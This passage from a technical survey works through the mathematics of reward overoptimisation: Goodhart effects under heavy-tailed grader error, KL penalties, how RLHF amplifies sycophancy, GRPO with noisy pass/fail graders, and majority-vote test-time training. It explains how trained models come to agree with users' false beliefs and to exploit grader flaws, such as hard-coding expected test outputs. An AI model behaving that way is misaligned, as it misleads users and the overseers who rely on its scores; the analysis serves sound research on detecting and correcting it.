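To find out, look for a number k that makes V − kU uncorrelated with U. The covariance of V and U is σ_V², and the variance of U is σ_V² + σ_E², so k is the first divided by the second. Because these variables are jointly normal, uncorrelated also means independent. The score therefore carries no information about V − kU, whose mean stays at zero, and the expected true reward is ku:

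$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U=u] = u\,\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

This is regressional Goodhart in its simplest form. If the error's standard deviation is twice that of the true reward, k is 1/5, so an output that scores 10 has an expected true reward of 2. The next table applies this to best-of-N sampling, with the standard deviation of the true reward set to 1.

| Samples N | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | True reward with a perfect grader |
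|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.12 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.45 | 3.24 |

The flawed grader gives 45% of the perfect grader's gain at every N, matching the 0.45 correlation between its score and the true reward. Each increase in N adds less to the gain, but never reduces it.

The score becomes a worse guide to differences among the best outputs as selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, measure this by the correlation between score and goal within the top-scoring share α of all candidates. If errors are normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero as α shrinks, but extremely slowly. Selection is roughly safe by this measure while α exceeds exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε is the error's standard deviation divided by the goal's. For an ε of one quarter, this threshold is about 1 in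 3,000. Beyond it, the selected candidates' scores are so similar that the remaining differences in score are mostly error.

### Rare, extreme errors

The favourable result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a value above x eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive t. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, and power laws are heavy-tailed.

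Suppose the true reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold. The table compares three kinds of independent error: normal with a standard deviation of 1, exponential with a mean of 1, and a power law in which the chance of an error above x is x⁻³ for x ≥ 1.

| Threshold | Mean true reward, normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
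|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

A good output with a true reward of 1 needs an error of at least 9 to pass a threshold of 10, while a worthless output with a true reward of 0 needs an error of at least 10. With normal errors, the good output is about 15,000 times as likely to pass, so nearly all the outputs that pass are good. With exponential errors, it is 2.7 times as likely to pass at every threshold above 1. With power-law errors, it is only 1.37 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 10, and at a threshold of 100 the two outputs are almost equally likely to pass.

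El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove the plateau shown in the exponential column and call it *weak* Goodhart, meaning that further optimisation is useless but harmless. They use *strong* Goodhart for a negative correlation between score and goal among the top candidates, which they find when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's. Further optimisation then lowers the true reward, as in the last column.

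Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove similar results for true rewards with no upper limit. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, the expected true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true reward returns to the base policy's average. They call this return *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the selected outputs are on average no worse than randomly chosen ones, only worse than those from stopping at a lower threshold.

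Heavy tails also make scores in the harmful range much more common. In the power-law example, about one output in 850 scores above 10, so a developer who samples a thousand answers will often find one. With normal errors, only about one output in 10²⁰ scores that high.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If ρ is the overall correlation between score and goal, selecting a smaller share of candidates than √(ρ⁻² − 1) may be counterproductive. By this rule, a developer should keep at least about half of the candidates when the correlation is 0.9, and at least about 14% when it is 0.99. Safely selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. A grader that looks excellent on ordinary outputs could therefore still be too inaccurate for best-of-100 selection.

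In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, the error is no longer independent of the goal. It can average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal, yet have a thicker tail where the goal is low. Selecting for high scores then favours outputs with low goal values, because the most extreme overestimates occur there. If the tail gets thicker without limit as the goal falls, the expected goal among the selected outputs also falls without limit. They call this *infinite* Goodhart.

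### What a KL penalty prevents

With the usual penalty on KL divergence from the base policy π₀, training aims for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where a larger β means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure. If a best policy exists, it reweights the base policy's outputs by the exponential of their scores:

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta U(y)}$$

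When the score is V + E, the weight is $e^{\beta V}$ times $e^{\beta E}$. If V and E are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the student gains exactly as much true reward as it would from a perfect grader at the same β. The error only makes the student move further from the base policy for the same gain, because the student also raises E, which has no value. Kwa and colleagues prove that if both parts are light-tailed and the true reward has no upper limit, the student's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

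This argument fails for heavy-tailed errors, because the average of $e^{\beta E}$ is then infinite for every positive β. No best policy exists, and the student can reach any score with almost no KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show this by moving a tiny amount of probability to outputs with extremely high scores.

Suppose the chance of a score above x is x⁻³ under the base policy, so scores above 1,000 have a chance of one in a billion. A new policy that gives those scores 0.5% of its probability raises the mean score by more than 5 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.07 nats. A policy that gives 0.0005% of its probability to scores above a million also raises the mean by more than 5 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.00014 nats. If the base policy's scores had an exponential tail with mean 1 instead, moving the same probability to the same scores would give a KL divergence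 of about 5 nats in either case.

The penalty keeps the student close to the base policy in this example, but the higher score comes entirely from rare outputs that the grader may be overrating. The other 99.5% of outputs come from the same distribution as before, so their true reward hasn't improved. Kwa and colleagues show that the result carries over to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text.

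The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it probably will when a developer holds the KL divergence at a fixed value. They imagine a student that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the grader, and how severe each exploit is. Once the score is large, making the exploits more severe and the ordinary answers worse raises it more efficiently than exploiting less often. Bounding the grader's scores avoids this problem but can introduce another. For example, clipping a trading agent's profits and losses gives it no incentive to limit the size of losses beyond the cutoff.

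To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two public ones. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts from a chat model as well. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, though the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme scores also found little to exploit. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and a light-tailed score is strong but not conclusive evidence of a light-tailed error.

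According to these findings, light-tailed, independent errors cannot produce overoptimisation, yet Gao and colleagues had measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward. In one of their examples, the true reward is normal with variance 1. The grader makes errors with variance 4 on mediocre outputs, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, and scores all others perfectly. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. But an output with a true reward above 10 occurs less than once in 10²² samples, while a mediocre output with a score above 10 occurs about once in two million. Almost every output with a very high score is therefore mediocre.

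### An example with three outputs

Dependence can also push the true reward below the base policy's level. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example with one prompt and three possible outputs. The score is 60% true reward and 40% a spurious feature, which is strongest in the third output.

| Output | Base probability | True reward | Spurious feature | Score |
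|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The grader ranks the two common outputs correctly, and under the base policy its score is positively correlated with the true reward. Its one serious mistake concerns an output that appears 2% of the time. Reweighting by $e^{\beta U}$ gives these results:

| Pressure β | Probability of output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Mean score | Mean true reward | KL in nats |
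|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 200 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

Output 1 scores 0.14 points higher than output 2, while output 3 scores only 0.02 points higher than output 1. At β = 20, the larger gap has multiplied the odds of output 1 against output 2 by $e^{2.8}$, or about 16, and the smaller gap has multiplied the odds of output 3 against output 1 by only about 1.5. The student therefore first replaces mediocre answers with good ones. By β = 200, output 2 has almost disappeared, and the 0.02-point gap has multiplied the odds of output 3, the worst answer, against output 1, the best, by about 55.

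Mean true reward peaks at about 0.862, near β = 29, and drops below the base policy's level once β exceeds about 121. The KL divergence is about 0.6 nats at the peak and 1.1 nats at the second point. A suitable KL penalty would therefore work well here, unlike in the heavy-tailed case. But the mean score rises throughout, so the developer can't use it to find the peak.

### When a behaviour becomes more common

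Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact condition for when optimisation makes any particular behaviour more common. Let g measure the behaviour in an output, for example 1 if the output contains a false claim and 0 if it doesn't. Its average after training is the base policy's average of $g\,e^{\beta U}$ divided by Z, the base policy's average of $e^{\beta U}$. Subtracting the average of g before training leaves a covariance under the base policy:

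$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\,e^{\beta U}\right)$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with $e^{\beta U}$. Under weak pressure, $e^{\beta U}$ is close to $1 + \beta U$, so the behaviour spreads when it covaries positively with the score itself. If an output either has the behaviour or doesn't, this happens when outputs with it score higher on average than outputs without it.

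In the three-output example, output 3 scores 0.64 and the other two average 0.55, so output 3 becomes more likely as soon as optimisation begins. As with the front-on trucks, the error becomes more common even though the average improves. The probability of output 3 more than doubles by β = 20, while the mean true reward rises by 0.11.

Shapira and colleagues also derive the rate of change at any pressure:

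$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g,\,U)$$

This covariance is calculated over the current policy's outputs, not the base policy's. If g is the true reward, the formula shows that true reward rises while it covaries positively with the score among the student's current outputs, and falls once the covariance turns negative, which is when overoptimisation begins. In the three-output example this happens near β = 29, when the student rarely produces output 2 and the grader ranks most of the remaining pairs wrongly. A developer who checks the grader only on the base policy's outputs would miss the change. Comparing the grader's scores with some true rewards on fresh student outputs would show the covariance shrinking before the true reward falls.

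Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. If q is the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher than a given output, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\,q^{N-1}\right)$$

For large N, $q^{N-1}$ is close to zero except at the very highest scores, so a behaviour becomes more common if it is overrepresented among the outputs with those scores. Output 3 has the top score, so best-of-50 selects it whenever it appears among the 50 samples, which happens 64% of the time. The mean true reward of best-of-50 is therefore only 0.58.

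Strong pressure can reverse the effect of weak pressure. Suppose answers that agree with a user's mistake always score 1, while answers that correct it score 0, except for an excellent 1% that score 5. Agreement scores higher on average, 1 against 0.05, so weak pressure makes it more common. Above about β = 1.05, the few excellent corrections outweigh this advantage, and agreement becomes less common than under the base policy. Strong pressure can also make bad outputs more common after weak pressure has made them less common, as when a rare bad output has the highest score.

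### How rater bias enters the reward

Shapira and colleagues apply the theorem to *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. Optimisation can spread a preference for agreement only if the reward model has picked one up from its human raters. Most reward models assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that raters prefer answer y to answer y′ depends on the difference between their rewards:

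$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

The difference in reward equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$. If raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correct one 60% of the time, the model has to give the agreeing answer a reward that is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of this bias more precise but doesn't remove it.

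When answers differ in other ways too, the effect of weak optimisation on sycophancy depends on the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one, averaged across all such pairs. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly and data are unlimited, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers. If it is positive, weak optimisation increases sycophancy.

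Agreement can win most comparisons and still have negative average log-odds of winning. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% endorse something so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall. But a 1% win rate has log-odds of about −4.6, which brings the average down to −0.09, so very weak optimisation pressure reduces agreement. The effect reverses as the pressure increases, because optimisation eliminates the absurd answers and leaves the plausible ones, which outscore corrections. By about β = 0.1, agreement is back at the base policy's level, and it continues to rise.

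If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters imperfectly, the mean gap can have the opposite sign from the average log-odds. Shapira and colleagues bound this effect. When every relevant preference, real or predicted, lies between 10% and 90%, an average log-odds of 0.41 guarantees a positive mean gap only if the model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

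Raters can favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder or more supportive, or because they hold the same false belief as the user. Shared false beliefs should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with a chatbot's thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that reward models would be less sycophantic if independent people provided the ratings. Independent raters could still favour agreement because it seems kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's misconception.

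### Why a confident base policy is protected

For a behaviour that an output either has or lacks, the covariance theorem takes a simpler form. Let p be the behaviour's probability under the base policy, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of $e^{\beta U}$ over outputs with and without it. Then

$$\text{change in probability} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base policy shows the behaviour half the time and close to zero when it almost never does. For example, if a model reliably says that muscle can't turn into fat, even to users who believe it can, training has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

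Equivalently, optimisation multiplies the odds of the behaviour by m₁/m₀, whatever those odds were before. If every agreeing answer has a reward 0.41 higher than every correction, the multiplier is 1.5 to the power β.

| Agreement under the base policy | After β = 1 | After β = 5 | After β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.8% | 5% |

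If the base policy is equally likely to agree or disagree and β is 1, the student agrees 60% of the time, the same rate at which the raters preferred agreement. Stronger optimisation moves the student towards agreeing every time, much as a student that rounds a teacher's labels turns a 60% error rate into 100%.

Confidence slows this process but doesn't stop it. Shapira and colleagues describe the effect as nearly eliminated when p(1 − p) is close to zero. That holds under moderate optimisation pressure, but a base policy that agrees only 1% of the time still reaches 37% at β = 10. The theoretical model rules out amplification only for behaviour that the base policy never shows. It is also idealised, because it assumes unlimited preference data and training that reaches the best policy for each prompt separately. A real network that learns to agree on uncertain questions may also start agreeing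 on ones it could have answered correctly.

### A minimal correction and its cost

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The penalty for a given prompt is

$$\lambda^* = \max\left\{0,\;\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

This cancels the multiplier m₁/m₀ when it exceeds 1 and does nothing otherwise. In the example, the penalty is 0.41 at every β, and agreement stays at the base policy's level. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF produces, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities of answers within each group, so the student can still learn to prefer clear corrections to confusing ones.

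The correction lowers the highest value training can reach on its objective, which is score minus KL penalty. For an undecided base policy and β = 5, ordinary RLHF reaches 0.29 if responses that correct the user score 0. The corrected policy reaches 0.20 and is 0.44 nats away from the ordinary one. This is not a loss of true reward, because part of the lost score was a reward for sycophancy. The correction also leaves in place any sycophancy the base policy already had.

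Penalising a model for endorsing users' false beliefs is probably harder in practice. During training, the developer has to know which beliefs are false and reliably detect when an answer endorses them. People often hint at a belief instead of stating it, and an answer can support a belief by leaving something out. An agreement detector is therefore another flawed grader, and a student optimised against it may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

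Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation for large-scale training. Shapira and colleagues propose a single penalty for all prompts containing false beliefs, but this limits agreement only on average, so agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others. They did not test their correction in training.

### Whether to limit optimisation

A developer who can't repair the grader can still optimise its score less strongly. Gans recommends a stronger KL penalty when the reward may be wrong. When the extra computing power is available, he prefers to leave the model broadly capable and apply preferences afterwards, by choosing among its outputs. Choosing by the same flawed score would be no safer, as best-of-50 shows in the three-output example, but the developer could later replace the grader without retraining the model. In that example,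 a student trained to the limit produces only output 3, so even a perfect grader would have nothing better to choose. With 50 samples from the base policy, a perfect grader could almost always choose output 1.

Maier and colleagues argue more broadly from the tail results that nobody can tell in advance whether further optimisation will be useful, useless or harmful, because the gap between a developer's intent and a model's behaviour has no known mathematical description. They consider harm the plausible default because the favourable cases require narrow conditions. They fear an irreversible loss of control over general-purpose AI, so they call for a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

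The theory supports the premise that scores alone don't reveal the turning point. It gives less support to the claim about the default. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light-tailed scores in the two reward models they examined, although dependent errors could still cause harm. Maier and colleagues also don't show how much optimisation is too much, and the uncertainty that hides the turning point makes it hard to choose a limit. If developers can measure true reward on samples of the student's outputs, they can stop optimising soon after that reward begins to fall. That is enough if the damage is a batch of poor answers, but not if a single output can do irreversible harm.

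## Theory: learning from a pass/fail grader that makes mistakes

Many graders, including unit tests, answer checkers and language models used as judges, return only a pass or a fail. Because there are only two possible scores, the model has no extreme scores to pursue, and the grader's errors cannot be heavy-tailed. The outcome of training depends instead on which wrong outputs the grader accepts and how often.

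Developers commonly train on such verdicts with *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO. Each step has four parts:

1. The student writes a group of outputs, say eight, for the same prompt.
2. The grader gives each output a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's *advantage*.
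4. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

If two of the eight outputs pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each passing output has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from the prompt.

### The sign of Youden's index

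In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived how GRPO changes the share p of wrong outputs when the grader makes mistakes. If the grader accepts a correct output with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, the difference J = a − b is *Youden's index*, a measure from diagnostic testing. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong outputs equally often.

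The mean reward is q = (1 − p)a + pb = a − Jp, and its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). The average advantages are therefore

$$\text{correct: } \frac{a-q}{\sigma} = \frac{Jp}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{wrong: } \frac{b-q}{\sigma} = -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

To see how these change p, write the student's tendency to be wrong as log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)). A small increase in z raises the log-probability of a wrong output at rate 1 − p and changes that of a correct one at rate −p. GRPO moves z by the average of advantage times this rate over the outputs the student samples. With learning rate η,

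$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta\left[p\,(1-p)\cdot\frac{-J(1-p)}{\sigma} + (1-p)(-p)\cdot\frac{Jp}{\sigma}\right] = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p(1-p)$$

Each unit of change in z changes p by p(1 − p), which gives the result:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Apart from the minus sign and J, nothing on the right can be negative, so the sign of J determines whether the share of wrong outputs grows or shrinks. If J is positive, the share falls toward zero. If J is negative, it rises toward one, and if J is zero, it stays the same on average. For a grader that flips every verdict with the same probability, J is positive exactly when that probability is below one half, which is the threshold for random label errors.

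The table applies the equation to a student that starts out wrong half the time.

| Accepts correct outputs | Accepts wrong outputs | J | Initial rate of change of p | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | −0.125η | 10% wrong at time 5.3/η |
| 90% | 70% | 0.2 | −0.031η | 10% wrong at time 23/η |
| 90% | 95% | −0.05 | +0.012η | 90% wrong at time 64/η |

A student trained with the second grader learns to give correct outputs, even though that grader accepts most wrong ones. The third grader accepts correct outputs at the same rate, but its student slowly learns to give wrong ones. The pass rate rises in both cases, from 80% towards 90% with the second grader and from 92.5% towards 95% with the third, so a developer who watches only the pass rate can't tell which student is improving.

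### What noise costs when J is positive

Rad and colleagues summarise their result as "rate, not fate", meaning that while J stays positive, noise changes how fast the student learns but not where it ends up. The slowdown can grow as the student improves. The second grader in the table takes 4.4 times as long as a perfect one to bring the share of wrong outputs down to 10%, and 8.6 times as long to bring it down to 1%. A grader that rejects some correct outputs still gives fail grades when the student is nearly always right. These grades keep σ large, so p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, compared with 1/t² when the grader accepts every correct output.

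Students can also learn at different speeds from graders with the same J. Suppose a strict grader accepts 30% of correct outputs and no wrong ones, and a lenient grader accepts every correct output and 70% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.3 for both. By the equation, a student that is wrong 90% of the time learns 2.6 times as fast from the strict grader as from the lenient one. The ratio reverses when the student is wrong 10% of the time, and the speeds are equal at 50%. False acceptances therefore do more harm on hard problems, as they did in Rad and colleagues' training runs.

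The promise of an unchanged endpoint also requires unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a penalty of strength γ that pulls the student back towards the base policy's error rate p₀, training settles where

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - \frac{\eta}{\gamma}\cdot\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p(1-p)$$

If p₀ is 50% and η/γ is 10, a model trained with a perfect grader gets 7% of outputs wrong and one trained with the second grader in the table gets 26% wrong, a difference that more training doesn't remove.

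A developer who knows both error rates can correct the rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) replaces each reward r with (r − b)/J, where b is the share of wrong outputs that the grader passes and J is the share of correct outputs it passes minus b. For the grader that passes 90% of correct outputs and 70% of wrong ones, a pass becomes 1.5 and a fail −3.5. Correct outputs then average 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 3.5 = 1, and wrong ones average 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 3.5 = 0, the same as with a perfect grader. However, the corrected rewards have much larger random variation, which grows as J approaches zero. Gupta and Joshi (2026) also point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of such graders, that the correction has to come after GRPO's normalisation, which would otherwise cancel it.

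### When the grader always accepts one kind of mistake

Rad and colleagues extend their equation to many kinds of correct and wrong output. The sign of J still decides the outcome, but only because they assume every wrong output is equally likely to pass. Real graders pass some wrong outputs more often than others. For example, a test suite that omits empty inputs accepts every program that fails only on those. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes the errors of real test suites as persistent for each task.

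Suppose half of the base policy's outputs are correct, and the grader accepts 90% of them. Another 37.5% contain ordinary mistakes, which pass 60% of the time, and the remaining 12.5% contain a mistake that always passes. The grader then accepts 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 100% = 70% of wrong outputs, so it has the same J of 0.2 as the second grader above.

Rad and colleagues also derive a variant with the simplest arithmetic, in which each update carries a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. In this variant, normalising the rewards affects only how fast the policy changes, and the policy follows the usual exponential reweighting, with each output type's acceptance rate as its score.

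| Pressure β | Correct | Ordinary mistakes | Always-accepted mistake | Pass rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 80% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 58% | 24% | 18% | 85% | 0.13 |
| 5.5 | 63% | 9% | 27% | 90% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 58% | 2% | 40% | 93% | −0.08 |
| 30 | 17% | 0% | 83% | 98% | −0.10 |

At first the student replaces ordinary mistakes with both correct outputs and the accepted mistake. The accepted mistake therefore makes up a growing share of the wrong outputs. This raises the average acceptance rate for wrong outputs from 70% towards 100%, so J falls even though the grader doesn't change. Accuracy peaks when J reaches zero. Plain GRPO has the same final result, because once the ordinary mistakes are gone, the two-class equation applies with J = 0.9 − 1 = −0.1.

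If the accepted mistake starts out much rarer, the student improves for longer before the reversal, and a developer who stops training early enough may never see the reversal.

Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the two acceptance rates may drift, in which case their equation gives only the direction at that moment. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) argues more strongly that J doesn't capture systematic errors, because the student can learn to trigger or avoid them. Random errors keep the same rates throughout training. Some evidence of drift comes from outside reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong outputs from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

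Drift can also help. Suppose half the outputs are correct, but a badly written checker accepts only the 5% of correct outputs that use one format. It also accepts a random 10% of wrong outputs. J is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the equation predicts collapse. But correct outputs in the accepted format always pass, while all others pass at most 10% of the time. Under the same reweighting, accuracy dips by about half a percentage point and then rises to 84% at β = 5, because the student learns the format. The student can learn to avoid a systematic false rejection as long as the checker still accepts some other kind of correct output.

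### Mistakes and correct outputs with equal scores

In the reweighting variant, accuracy rises whenever the current J is positive. Under plain GRPO, accuracy can fall even when J is positive. Suppose 10% of outputs are correct, 60% contain a mistake that the grader accepts and 30% contain a mistake that it rejects. The grader accepts every correct output, so J is 1 − 60/90, or 0.33. Correct outputs and accepted mistakes have the same advantage, but the student writes the accepted mistake six times as often, so GRPO reinforces it six times as often. The accepted mistake becomes more common, and both correct and rejected outputs become rarer, until no rejected outputs are left and learning stops.

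Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for this, again for a grader that accepts all correct outputs. Let A be the pass rate, u the share of passing outputs that are wrong, and $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ the changes to the model's parameters that most quickly raise the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected outputs. Under plain gradient ascent on the pass rate, the odds that a passing output is wrong change at the rate

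$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{u}{1-u} = A(1-A)\left[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + u\,\|s_H-s_G\|^2\right]$$

The first term in the brackets is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted mistakes over correct outputs. For example, a student that learns to match the expected results of a few visible tests may do so even more easily by writing those results directly into its program. The second term is never negative and grows with u, so accepted mistakes tend to spread faster the more common they are. In Moya and colleagues' simulations of a simple model, accuracy rose when 10% of passing outputs were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were, and fell throughout when 50% were.

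They also prove that nobody can detect this from the training record, even if it includes every output, verdict and gradient, because the record would look the same if all the accepted outputs were correct. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on that record can guarantee fewer accepted mistakes without risking correct outputs.

Auditing some accepted outputs to get their true labels removes this limit. Moya and colleagues add a correction that trains the student away from the mistakes the audits find, after removing the part of the correction that would affect the pass rate. Because the correction leaves the pass rate unchanged, any accepted mistakes it eliminates must be replaced by correct outputs. Their guarantee requires the audits to cover the mistakes the student makes and the correction to outweigh the effect of the grader's rewards.

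### Outputs that the student never produces

The factor p²(1 − p)² is zero when p is 0 or 1. If the student never produces a correct answer to a prompt, even a perfect grader has nothing to reward, and the student stays wrong. Learning is also slow when p is close to 0. With a perfect grader, a student that is right 1% of the time improves about 127 times more slowly than one that is right half the time, and 92% of that student's groups of eight outputs contain no correct answer.

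The same barrier stops the student from learning mistakes it never makes, as with sycophancy. The barrier isn't absolute, because a real network shares its parameters across prompts. Training on easier problems may therefore lead the student to its first correct answer on a hard one.

### The student's own majority as grader

A developer with no answer key can build a grader from the student's own answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced *test-time reinforcement learning*, in which the student answers each question 64 times. The most common answer becomes the label, each matching output gets a reward of 1, and GRPO trains the student on 32 of the outputs.

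J then depends on the question. Suppose 40% of the answers to a question are correct, 25% give one particular wrong answer and the rest are scattered. The most common answer is right, so the grader accepts every correct output and no wrong one, and J is 1. On another question, 30% of answers are correct, but 40% give the same wrong answer. The grader now rejects every correct output and accepts 40 of every 70 wrong ones, so J is −0.57. In both cases the leading answer's share m grows as a correct answer's would under a perfect grader:

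$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \eta\,[m(1-m)]^{3/2}$$

Training therefore drives the first question to 100% accuracy and the second to zero. Across a whole set of questions, the effect resembles a student rounding a teacher's labels. Suppose the leading answer is right on 60 of 100 questions, where the student averages 45% accuracy, and wrong on the other 40, where it averages 20%. Overall accuracy rises from 35% to 60%, but accuracy on the 40 falls to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes from round to round.

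With a finite number of votes, chance also affects whether the wrong label wins. In the second question, the correct answer would lead in about one in six groups of 64 votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling variation from the bias that would remain with unlimited votes. More votes reduce only the variation, and the bias generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

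The share of correct rewards is a poor guide to whether training will promote correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which only 37% of majority labels were right at the start of training but 92% of rewards were, because most wrong answers don't match a wrong majority. Now suppose 5% of answers are correct, 15% share one wrong answer and 80% are scattered among other wrong answers. A grader that rewards only the most common answer rejects the scattered 80%, so 80% of its rewards are correct. But it also rewards the shared wrong answer and rejects the correct one, so J is −0.16 and training promotes the shared wrong answer.

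If training on one question didn't affect answers to others, accuracy could never exceed the share of questions on which the leading answer was right at the start. Zuo and colleagues found that trained models did exceed this limit, and that majority-vote accuracy also rose during training. This is likely because the same parameters are used for every question, so what a student learns from questions with correct labels can change its leading answer on others. There is more time for this to happen on questions with scattered answers, because a leading answer with a small share grows slowly. However, shared parameters could also spread a popular mistake from some questions to others.

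*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks two measures that don't require true labels: how dominant each leading answer is and how often that answer changes. These measures can reveal an unsettled vote, but they can't distinguish a stable wrong majority from a correct one.

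## Experiments in which students learn from a teacher's labels

According to the theory, a student corrects the teacher errors that it finds hard to learn and keeps the ones it finds easy. Experiments are needed to find out which kind real teachers make. Burns and colleagues ran the first large set of these experiments in 2023, with language models from the GPT-4 family. These models share GPT-4's general design and pretraining data, but the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

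Each experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small model on half of a dataset with true labels. This model is the teacher, and it labels the other half.
2. Train a larger model on the teacher's labels.
3. Train a fresh copy of the larger model on true labels, to find the ceiling.

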